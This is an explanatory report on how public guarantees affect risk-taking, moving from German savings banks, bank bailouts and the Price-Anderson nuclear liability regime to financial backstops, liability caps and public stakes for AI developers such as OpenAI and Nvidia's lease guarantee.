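Governments usually grant guarantees during crises, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the guarantee from those of the crisis. Germany offers a cleaner test because its savings banks lost a guarantee in fairly calm times. Local governments own these banks, and until 2001 the state guaranteed their debts. Private banks complained of unfair competition, the European Union brought a lawsuit, and a decision in July 2001 phased out the guarantee over four years.

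*The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk-taking* (Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler, 2014) found that the savings banks responded by cutting off their riskiest borrowers. The paper's 2012 draft covers 87,702 business customers of 452 savings banks between 1996 and 2006. After the decision, the average borrower scored 7.7 percent higher on a measure of financial health that combines profits, sales and debts. The average loan shrank by 17.5 percent, and the interest borrowers paid above the risk-free rate rose by 0.88 percentage points. The 2010 draft put that increase at only 0.46 points, so its size is less certain than the other figures.

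A recession in 2002 and 2003 probably does not explain why the savings banks became more cautious, because 877 other German banks, which had never had this guarantee, became riskier over the same period. The savings banks that had lent to the riskiest borrowers also changed the most, as one would expect if the guarantee had encouraged that lending.

The savings banks took less risk after losing their guarantee, which goes against a simple version of the franchise-value argument. By that argument, a bank that loses a guarantee has to pay more to borrow, so its future profits shrink and it should take more risk because it has less to lose. Investors did demand higher yields on the savings banks' bonds as soon as they heard the news. Hainz also describes lower credit ratings, higher funding costs and a loss of franchise value at the Landesbanken, larger regional banks that lost the same guarantee.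 The reduction in moral hazard apparently had a stronger effect on the savings banks' risk-taking than the loss of franchise value.

Franchise value may still have mattered. In the 2010 draft, savings banks that faced more local competition had riskier borrowers, as Keeley would have predicted. Some of the earlier lending may also have been a public service rather than gambling. The law requires savings banks to give local households and firms easy access to credit, and a bank with a guarantee may have lent to weak firms for that reason. If so, some of the borrowers it later turned away may have been worth helping.

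### Banks that expected help

A bank can expect a government rescue without being promised one. The effect of that expectation on risk-taking is hard to measure because governments mostly rescue banks that are already in trouble, so rescues and risk would be correlated even if no bank had ever counted on help.

Dam and Koetter (2012), in *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard*, got around this by using local politics. In Germany between 1995 and 2006, political conditions in a region helped explain which banks got rescued, but not how risky those banks were. If banks take more risk where politics makes a rescue more likely, the expectation of a rescue is probably the reason. Dam and Koetter found that a large increase in that expectation (two standard deviations) raised a bank's chance of serious distress from 6.6 to 9.4 percent.

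The method fails if politics affects risk other than through banks' expectations of rescue. Politicians who are quick to rescue a local bank might also press it to lend to struggling local employers, which would make the bank riskier even if it expected no help.

*Did the Bailout Encourage Risk-Taking?* (Duchin and Sosyura, 2011) reports that the United States bailed out more than 700 firms under a law passed in 2008. Banks had to apply for the public capital, and some applications failed. *Safer ratios, riskier portfolios* (Duchin and Sosyura, 2014) therefore compares approved banks with those whose applications failed. It also uses records of individual mortgages and company loans to account for changes in who was asking for credit.

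The rescued banks made riskier loans and bought riskier securities, but mostly within the same broad class of asset. Capital rules often treat everything in a class alike, so a bank that replaces a 5 percent loan to a strong company with a 9 percent loan to a weak one may need no more capital. The rescued banks therefore looked safer by the official ratios, while their share prices became more volatile and their risk of default rose. Slides on an early version of *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios* report that these banks' beta, the percentage by which their shares typically move when the whole market moves by 1 percent, rose from 0.80 in 2008 to 1.01 in 2009. Risk increased most at banks with weaker governance, judged in the slides by whether the chief executive also chaired the board and how much expertise the directors had.

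Officials chose which applications to approve, so approved and rejected applicants may have differed from the start. Duchin and Sosyura also left out the largest banks, according to Esade's *Risky business*. The article describes a later study by Del Viva and colleagues, covering 1980 to 2014, which again found that bailouts encouraged rescued institutions to take risks.

### When a rival has the guarantee

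All of these studies look at how a guarantee affects the banks that have one. Gropp, Hakenes and Schnabel (2011), in *Competition, Risk-Shifting, and Public Bail-out Policies*, asked instead whether protecting one bank makes its unprotected rivals take more risk. They used credit ratings to judge which banks in developed countries could expect a rescue, then calculated the market share held by each bank's protected competitors. By this measure, a bank whose protected rivals held 60 percent of the market would face far more pressure from them than one whose protected rivals held 10 percent.

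Guarantees strongly increased risk-taking at the protected banks' competitors. The three economists found no evidence of an increase at the protected banks themselves, except those in outright public ownership.

In Hakenes and Schnabel's theoretical paper *Banks without Parachutes*, a bank that can expect a rescue has an incentive to expand. It competes harder for deposits, which reduces other banks' margins, and the unprotected banks respond by taking more risk.

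In the earlier example based on Hellmann's model, the bank gambled once it had to pay depositors more than 6.4 cents on the dollar. A protected rival could push the rate above that, and the bank would then gamble even though nobody had offered to rescue it.

This is the franchise-value argument again, except that here a government's promise to one firm erodes another firm's profits. It also helps explain the German results. The savings banks, which are publicly owned, took more risk while they had their guarantee, and public ownership is the only case in which Gropp, Hakenes and Schnabel found that protection made banks riskier.

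However, private German banks became riskier when the guarantee ended. If it had been pushing them to take risks, they should have become safer. The recession may have hidden an improvement. The banks in the larger study also weren't assigned their rivals at random, and markets with many protected banks may be unusual in other ways. The effect on rivals is plausible, and the theory behind it is clear, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence on the savings banks.

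### How the Price-Anderson Act covers a nuclear accident

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 gives owners of American reactors a different kind of protection. It limits what they would have to pay after an accident and requires them to arrange compensation for the public in advance. Congress has extended the Act five times, most recently until the end of 2065, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Ordinary American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so compensation would come mainly through the Act.

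| Who pays | Most they would pay for one accident |
|---|---|
| The insurer of the damaged site | $500 million |
| The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme, $158 million for each reactor | $15.0 billion |
| The same owners, through a 5% surcharge | $0.75 billion |
| Congress, if it chooses | No fixed amount |

The industry's liability therefore ends at about $16.3 billion. After a severe release of radiation, owners must give up most of their legal defences, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. But victims might wait for their money, because no owner has to pay more than $24.7 million a year for each reactor. At that rate, the second layer would take almost seven years to collect.

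The first layer is ordinary insurance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average premium for a site with one reactor at about $1.1 million in 2025. No accident has yet exhausted this layer. The 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, which led to the most claims, cost the insurers about $71 million.

ANI's *Insurance*, a page from the pool that insures the sites, notes that the industry pays for the whole second layer. Owners pay nothing toward it until an accident exceeds the first layer. They then owe the same amount for each reactor they own, so a company with one reactor would pay only about 1 percent of the second layer even if it caused the accident. If that company could make a $15 billion accident 0.1 percentage points less likely, it would save the industry $15 million on average, but save itself only about $158,000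 in these payments.

The arrangement does give each owner a reason to share safety lessons and press careless companies to improve, because a mistake at another company's plant could cost it $158 million for each reactor it owns. An owner whose own plant had a serious accident would also lose the reactor and its income. The reactor sales of the 1990s suggest that this risk can be a strong reason for care.

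### Whether the liability cap is a subsidy

Critics call the Price-Anderson Act an unjustified subsidy because it lowers the industry's insurance costs and shields owners from part of the liability for the worst conceivable accident. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 damaged three Japanese reactors and caused more than $90 billion in harm to the public, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. The Act would limit what owners pay for a similar accident at three American reactors to $47.8 billion.

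Supporters answer that victims get a reliable source of money, probably sooner than through an ordinary lawsuit. An American Nuclear Society briefing, quoted in World Nuclear News' *US nuclear liability premiums adjusted*, describes the insurance as coming "at no cost to the public or the government".

Taxpayers have so far paid nothing for damage above the cap from an accident at a commercial reactor, but a guarantee can be valuable before anyone calls on it. Suppose a single reactor could cause a $90 billion accident. If the chance is one in 10,000 each year, the expected harm above the cap is about $7.4 million a year for that reactor, several times its insurance premium. If the chance is one in a million, it is $74,000. Such accidents are too rare for anyone to determine the probability from experience.

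The industry still considers the cap a precondition for building new reactors, which is good evidence that it is worth something. Removing it wouldn't necessarily help victims, though, because a utility worth $10 billion couldn't pay a $16 billion claim by itself. The Act collects from every reactor owner, so it could give victims more than the company at fault owns.

Small reactors have a much more obvious public guarantee. If a reactor produces less than 100 megawatts of electricity, its owner needs no more than $74 million of insurance. The federal government would pay any further damages up to $560 million.

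### The safety rules that accompany the cap

Financial liability gives owners only part of the incentive they need, so safety also depends heavily on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. After Three Mile Island, the commission feared that owners might be unable to pay to clean up their own sites. It now requires them to carry at least $1.06 billion of insurance for that purpose.

Congress has authorized the liability cap until 2065, but the safety rules can change much sooner. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a 553-page revision of its licensing rules. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes the revision as possibly the most consequential in a generation. In its announcement, the NRC says the new rules would be more flexible and based more on risk and results, and its chairman, Ho Nieh, says the proposal removes "rigid frameworks". Flexible rules may be just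 as safe, but if they turned out to be weaker, reactor owners would keep their protection from liability while facing less of the supervision that helps justify it.

### Limiting moral hazard

The simplest remedy is to rescue the business but not its owners. If the government takes over a failed firm and cancels its shares, customers keep their service, but the owners lose everything. In the baseline example, the owners' expected loss from a risky year stays at $9 billion even if the government saves the business every time. A milder penalty can also make care worthwhile. If the firm expects a rescue in 60 percent of failures, its owners need to lose only about 8 percent of the franchise in each rescue.

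Such penalties stop working once the owners have nothing left to lose, as the savings and loan crisis showed. A regulator therefore has to act while the firm still has some capital. In 1991, Congress required bank regulators to intervene in stages as a bank's capital falls. Limits on dividends have a similar purpose, because they keep more of the shareholders' own money in the bank, where it absorbs losses first. *Payout Restrictions and Bank Risk Shifting* presents a model in which these limits prevent shareholders from taking out safe cash and leaving lenders with the risk.

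Replacing the managers after a rescue penalizes the people who chose the risks, even if they own few shares. But managers who expect to be dismissed may hide a problem or gamble on a recovery instead of asking for help early.

A guarantor can also charge for its promise. In the example with a 60 percent chance of rescue, the promise is worth 0.6 × 9 = $5.4 billion to the owners in a risky year and nothing in a careful one. Charging that amount only in risky years would turn the $4 billion gain into a loss. Charging it every year would make matters worse, because it would leave the gain at $4 billion while cutting the firm's careful profit from $10 billion to $4.6 billion and its expected loss from $3.6 billion to about $1.7 billion. The fixed premium for American deposit insurance in the 1980s had this fault.

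But a guarantor can base its fee on risk only if it can see the risk, and the banks Duchin and Sosyura studied became riskier while their official ratios improved. Supervisors need to look at individual loans, or at how a plant is run, rather than rely on a few broad ratios that a firm can meet without becoming safer.

The federal government covers the entire accident liability of the contractors that run its own nuclear facilities, so the prospect of paying damages gives them no reason to be careful. Instead, the Department of Energy can fine them for breaking safety rules even if nobody is hurt, and employees and directors who break those rules "knowingly and willfully" can face criminal penalties.

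## Backstops and guarantees for AI developers

The largest known guarantee for a frontier developer's obligations comes from the chip maker Nvidia, which promised in August 2026 to pay up to $105 billion if OpenAI defaults on its leases at a data centre campus in Ohio. The American government has made no comparable promise, though OpenAI has discussed several kinds of public support with it since 2025.

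### What OpenAI asked the government for

In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that a federal "backstop" could help finance the company's chips. She explained that a guarantee would make borrowing cheaper and let a company borrow more against the same assets. She soon withdrew the remark and later denied seeking a bailout, according to The Blaze's *OpenAI wants to make its losses public property* (2026). David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, replied that there would be no federal bailout for AI. He wrote that the United States had at least five major frontier developers, so if one failed, others would take its place.

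OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres. He said that if its bets proved wrong, "the market, not the government, will deal with it", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*. Altman had also called the government the insurer of last resort, but explained that he had meant for disasters such as an AI-assisted attack on critical infrastructure, not for a developer's losses.

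Yet OpenAI had asked the White House in a letter for "grants, cost-sharing agreements, loans, or loan guarantees" to expand industrial capacity. Altman's statement and the letter are compatible if the money goes to factories that make chips or electrical equipment. A guarantee for a factory protects the factory's lenders, but OpenAI's shareholders would still lose their investment if OpenAI failed. OpenAI would benefit indirectly, because its equipment would probably cost less.

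By June 2026, the talks were about giving the government shares. The Decoder describes a "Public Wealth Fund" that would hold OpenAI stock and pay Americans directly. In early July, Altman was suggesting that every leading developer contribute 5 percent of its equity, according to a Financial Times report cited in Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026). OpenAI's contribution would have been worth nearly $43 billion at its valuation then, according to SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI*. None of OpenAI's rivals had said whether they would take part, and Congress would probably have to create the fund.

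### What Nvidia signed in Ohio

OpenAI plans to lease the Ohio campus for 20 years from SB Energy, a developer owned by the Japanese investment company SoftBank. *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) explains that OpenAI needed a guarantor because it has no investment-grade credit rating. With Nvidia's guarantee, lenders can rely on the chip maker's finances instead.

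In late July, The Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia might guarantee about $250 billion. Nvidia's shares fell about 4.5 percent during the day, and by August 14 the proposed guarantee was below $120 billion, according to *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (Hong, 2026). The companies signed on August 17, with the guarantee capped at $105 billion. It covers the first 4.25 gigawatts of computing capacity, about half of the planned campus, and Nvidia can choose to support the rest later.

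OpenAI's need for this promise suggests that lenders don't expect the government to pay the company's debts. If they did, they would already have treated OpenAI as a safe borrower. They may still expect the government to help in a crisis that threatened the whole industry.

Nvidia is guaranteeing the value of the buildings more than the rent. Suppose it guarantees that a building and its lease will be worth $20 billion, and OpenAI stops paying rent. SB Energy must first look for another tenant at the same price, and then try to sell. If it recovers $14 billion, Nvidia pays the other $6 billion. The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI’s rent. It is backing the buildings* compares this to the arrangement behind a car lease.

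OpenAI has agreed to repay anything Nvidia pays out. State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026) points out that Nvidia would pay only after OpenAI had become insolvent or missed its rent, when OpenAI would be least able to repay. The site may also lose value just when Nvidia needs a new tenant. Anthropic might want the buildings if OpenAI failed because Anthropic had taken its customers, but few companies would want them if OpenAI failed because demand for AI had collapsed or governments had restricted large models after a disaster.

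Each building's guarantee takes effect only when the building is ready, and Nvidia expects the first to take effect in its financial year starting January 31, 2028. Nvidia told shareholders on November 17 that it had paid nothing under its guarantees, according to *Who Pays First* (Perera, 2026). As of the end of October, it could have owed at most $118 billion under all of them.

The guarantee protects SB Energy and, through it, the lenders who finance the campus. OpenAI's shareholders don't receive any of this money. The lenders may have less protection than the headline figure suggests. Perera found that SB Energy can sell a building and keep the right to Nvidia's payments. If the tenant then failed, the buyer's bank would be left with the building and no claim on Nvidia.

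But Nvidia could help OpenAI directly. If OpenAI's subsidiary misses a payment, the landlord has to send Nvidia a copy of the default notice, and Nvidia may pay the bill to keep the lease alive. Nvidia doesn't have to pay, but it would have a strong motive to if it expected OpenAI to recover and keep buying chips. In that case, a promise that formally protects lenders might also save OpenAI's shareholders.

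### Why Nvidia cares about solvency and wants more computing

A guarantor has a reason to watch the company it backs. For example, Nvidia would have to pay if OpenAI became insolvent, so it benefits if OpenAI avoids reckless borrowing. Nvidia's guarantee also ends if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating.

Nvidia became stricter about its financial backing in November. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said it was taking "a very strong look" at which companies to help, according to Observer's *Nvidia’s Colette Kress Signals the End of No-Strings A.I. Financing* (2026). Nvidia's commitments to smaller cloud companies now take effect only if those companies raise their own financing and get the computing capacity running. Kress described this as a clarification of existing terms. If a customer misses its construction deadlines, "our guarantee doesn't exist anymore", she said.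 This protects Nvidia's money and gives builders a reason to hurry.

Nvidia also earns more when a developer expands. According to Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, each generation of equipment at the Ohio site could bring the company $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue, and the site must use Nvidia's systems, with limited exceptions. Suppose Nvidia kept $75 billion of the first $150 billion after costs. If there were a 10 percent chance that OpenAI would default and Nvidia would have to pay the full $105 billion, the guarantee would cost Nvidia $10.5 billion on average. Nvidia could still expect to profit unless the chance of a full payout exceeded about 71 percent.

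This overstates Nvidia's gain if it could have sold the same chips to other customers, or if OpenAI defaults before buying all of them. Still, Nvidia can profit from the guarantee even if there is a substantial risk that OpenAI defaults. Kress made a similar point about Nvidia's investments in its partners, citing "the business they create for us" and calling the risk limited (Fortune, 2026).

Nvidia has less reason to ask how long OpenAI tests its models. Longer testing might delay the sales that fund OpenAI's next order of chips. Only missed rent or insolvency can lead to a payment under the guarantee, so a model could do great harm to outsiders without Nvidia having to pay, provided OpenAI kept paying its bills.

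Nvidia still has some reason to care about a shared hazard that each developer partly ignores. It sells to most of the leading developers, and Kress expects AI labs to provide about a quarter of its business next year. A catastrophe that closed the whole industry would cost Nvidia far more than one guarantee. But to act on this concern, Nvidia would have to learn which developer was being careless and be willing to refuse it chips, immediately losing sales.

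SB Energy may also be a weak monitor. OpenAI holds nearly 4 million warrants to buy SB Energy shares for one cent each, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia’s $3B Bet On SB Energy Anchors SoftBank Data-Center IPO Push*. SoftBank has invested in both companies. SB Energy warned investors that its board could face conflicts of interest when enforcing a lease against a tenant closely tied to it.

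### Whom each kind of support protects

Support can change either side of the care condition. It can also leave both alone and shift losses among lenders, victims and taxpayers.

| Support | Whom it mainly protects | Effect on the owners' reason to be careful | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt guarantee | Lenders and landlords | Indirect: the firm can borrow more, and its lenders charge less for risk | Nvidia has signed one for OpenAI |
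| Rescue that leaves the owners in place | Owners and lenders | Weakens it, because failure costs them less | No public promise |
| Public shareholding | Nobody directly | None, unless it makes a rescue more likely | Proposed |
| Liability cap or safe harbour | Owners, and lenders too | Weakens the motive to avoid harming others, even if the firm is solvent | Proposed in bills |
| State payment to victims | Victims | None, if the developer first pays all it can | Discussed |

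A debt guarantee can discourage or encourage risk-taking by a developer. Cheaper financing raises the developer's future profits, which gives it more to lose. But it also lets the developer take on larger fixed bills, and its shareholders may then prefer a gamble, as in the earlier example of a developer that owed $90 billion. A guarantor could discourage this by charging more as the risk rose. Nvidia received warrants for some earlier guarantees, but State of AI notes that Nvidia's August filing did not disclose what the company received for this one. If Nvidia was compensated mainly through exclusive chip sales, OpenAI wouldn't pay more for becoming riskier.

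A liability cap can lead a developer to release a model it would otherwise hold back. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion can earn $3 billion by releasing a model early, with a 2 percent chance of an accident that does $200 billion of harm. If it must pay for all the harm, its expected liability is $4 billion, so it waits. If the law caps its liability at $50 billion, its expected liability falls to $1 billion, so it releases the model. The developer would survive the accident with or without the cap, so a lender worried only about insolvency would have little reason to object. The early release exposes other people to $4 billion of expected harm, and under the cap $3 billion of that would go uncompensated.

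A cap on liability can also protect lenders. If a developer owed its victims $10 trillion, very little would be left for its lenders. If a cap limited the victims' claims to $50 billion, lenders could expect to recover much more, so they would have less reason to ask about safety before lending.

Payments from the state to victims have a milder effect, provided the developer pays first. If the same $1 trillion developer caused $10 trillion of harm, it would lose everything whether or not taxpayers covered the remaining $9 trillion. A promise to cover the remainder would therefore help victims without making the developer less careful. It would also give the government a financial reason to supervise developers. But if the state paid the victims and let the developer keep its business, it would protect the owners just as a liability cap does.

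### The government as a shareholder

A 5 percent public shareholding wouldn't by itself lead a developer to take more or less risk. In the baseline example, the owners gain $4 billion from a risky year but expect to lose $9 billion. If the government owns 5 percent, the other shareholders gain $3.8 billion and expect to lose $8.55 billion. Both amounts fall by 5 percent, so the careful course is still better for them.

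Critics worry that government shareholding would lead to bailouts. The Decoder compares the proposal to the 2008 financial crisis, because a government that owns shares in AI companies would have a financial reason to save them. An opinion column in The Blaze predicts that politicians would justify every later guarantee and bailout as protecting the public's stake. The firm in the example would take the risk if the shareholding convinced its owners that, in more than about 56 percent of failures, the government would save the firm and leave them in control.

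However, the government's direct financial interest would be fairly small. If the leading developers were together worth $4 trillion and the public owned 5 percent of each, a safety rule that cut their value by a tenth would cost the fund $20 billion, which is little for a national government. The political effect could matter more. If millions of people received a yearly payment from the fund, a rule that reduced the payment might be unpopular even if it prevented a much larger loss.

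The government already owns shares in other companies. According to SAN, it bought nearly 10 percent of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion and became the largest shareholder in the rare-earth miner MP Materials. Neither company was about to collapse, unlike General Motors, Chrysler and the insurer AIG when the government rescued them in the financial crisis. The purchases show that the government will take a stake in a company it considers strategically important, but they are weak evidence that it would rescue one from bankruptcy.

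Senator Bernie Sanders wants a much larger stake. The bill he planned in June, the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the shares of the largest AI companies, payable to a public fund. The Decoder reports that the government would also get voting rights and seats on the companies' boards. Government-appointed directors could consider harm to outsiders that private shareholders ignore, and vote for a delay that those shareholders would refuse. They could also press for speed if the government wanted higher payments or feared falling behind China.

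### Liability limits in exchange for safety duties

Some legislators would protect developers from lawsuits only if the developers accept certain duties, an arrangement known as a *safe harbour*. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would shield developers from civil suits over mistakes that doctors, lawyers and other professionals make when using AI, as long as the developer publishes technical information about the model and does not act recklessly. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027. An early version of California's SB 813 would have given developers a legal defence in injury and property damage cases if an approved private body had certified the model.

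Supporters of such a trade can argue that clear duties improve safety more than the distant threat of a lawsuit does. They can also point to the Price-Anderson Act, a similar bargain with nuclear reactor owners.

Whether the trade improves safety depends on what the developer would have done without it. Suppose a developer has a 1 percent chance each year of an accident for which it would owe $500 billion, so its expected liability is $5 billion a year. A $3 billion test would halve the chance of an accident. So would a $1 billion precaution that can't easily be written into a law.

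A developer that remains liable takes the cheaper precaution, because it saves $2.5 billion in expected liability. It then skips the test, because that would save only another $1.25 billion. If legislators offer complete immunity to any developer that runs the test, the developer runs it and drops the cheaper precaution. The chance of an accident is 0.5 percent in both cases, but with immunity the victims receive nothing. This immunity would improve safety here only if the required test cut the chance of an accident by more than half.

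The bargain looks better for the very largest harms. A developer worth $1 trillion already ignores most of the danger of a $10 trillion accident, so limiting its liability for that accident would sacrifice less deterrence than limiting it for one the developer could pay for. But a cap high enough to leave ordinary liability intact would be worth little to the developer, which couldn't pay more than it has anyway, so it wouldn't accept expensive duties in return.

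Certification also raises the problem of who chooses the certifier. If developers could pick among several private bodies, the certifiers would face the same pressure as New York's garages.

### Letting developers fail or taking them over

People who want public support usually make a strategic argument. According to The Blaze, OpenAI presented its request for loans and guarantees as a way to compete with China. The argument is that the country needs chips, power plants and data centres whichever developer succeeds, and private lenders may not finance enough of them. This justifies supporting equipment and power better than it justifies supporting a particular developer, because other companies could use the equipment and power if that developer failed.

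The US government controls the electricity for the Ohio campus, with funding from Japan, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick helps decide who gets it, according to people familiar with the matter quoted by Mint. If OpenAI failed, the government would have electricity meant for a data centre with no tenant. That would give officials a reason to keep the site running, though the arrangement doesn't commit them to saving OpenAI.

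In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report for the Open Markets Institute, Sherer warns that the AI boom increasingly looks like a speculative bubble and urges policymakers to prepare now to resist demands for a bailout if it bursts. A government that waits for the crisis may find that hospitals, banks and its own agencies depend on the failing company. Its refusal to help is more believable if customers can switch suppliers and a court can keep essential services running while the owners lose their shares.

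In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan E. Sanders want the government to rescue the two companies but not their investors. They doubt that either company can make a lasting profit, partly because competitors give away similar models, but they consider both too valuable to the public to lose. Under their plan, if investors abandoned the companies, the government would run model development as a national laboratory and computing as a public utility.

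Schneier and Sanders reject a "golden parachute" for executives or investors and would set pay at civil service levels. If the government did this, shareholders would lose as much as in an ordinary bankruptcy, so the prospect of nationalization wouldn't make them more willing to take risks. Lenders could still benefit. If the new agency took over the developer's leases in full, SB Energy would get its rent and Nvidia would owe nothing under its guarantee. To avoid this, the government would have to renegotiate those contracts or let some fail.

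One reader of the essay objected that the government needn't pay for the assets of failed AI companies because someone else will buy them. That may be right for chips and office leases, but it is less reassuring for a dangerous model, because creditors would want the highest price and the highest bidder might not be the most careful owner. A government could require its approval for the sale of such models without taking over the whole company.

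The essay appeared in August 2026, when several technology shares had fallen. Three months later, investors valued Anthropic at about $2 trillion, so the condition for nationalization hasn't been met. Schneier and Sanders also hope public ownership would replace rivalry with cooperation and limit the computing used for training. It might do so within one country, but a national laboratory could still race against a foreign one.

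### What support for one developer does to its rivals

Gropp, Hakenes and Schnabel found that a guarantee for one bank led its unprotected competitors to take more risk. The same could happen in AI if a guarantee lets one developer cut its prices.

Suppose support saves OpenAI $3 billion a year, and OpenAI passes all of it on to customers through lower prices. Rivals of the same size would have to match the cut. The firm in the earlier example stayed careful as long as it earned more than about $4.4 billion in a careful year. By that threshold, a rival whose profit fell from $10 billion to $7 billion would stay careful, but one whose profit fell from $6 billion to $3 billion would start to gamble. One guarantee is therefore unlikely to make a strong competitor reckless, but it could have that effect on a developer whose profits were already thin.

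Support also changes how close the race is. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a leader with a small lead has to cut safety to stay ahead. Guaranteed computing power would therefore make the race more dangerous if it helped a developer catch up, and perhaps safer if it helped the leader pull further ahead.

Rivals may respond by finding their own guarantors. The Next Web reports that Google made a similar arrangement for Anthropic in July. In October, Nvidia was in talks to guarantee debt for Nscale, a British cloud company that plans to build a data centre for Anthropic in West Virginia, according to The News International's *Nvidia in talks to back Nscale's $45bn Anthropic deal*. Neither company had signed anything. If every leading developer gets such help, none gains a price advantage, but all may take on more computing and larger bills than they otherwise would. Smaller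 developers without a rich supplier to back them would fall further behind.

Competition also affects which developers can expect a public rescue. Sacks's answer to Friar, that others would replace a failed developer, is believable only while there are several healthy ones. If a government limited entry to protect developers' profits, fewer companies could replace a failed one, and the remaining developers could more reasonably expect a rescue. Having many developers helps less if they all rely on the same suppliers and demand forecast, because a fall in demand could threaten them all at once.
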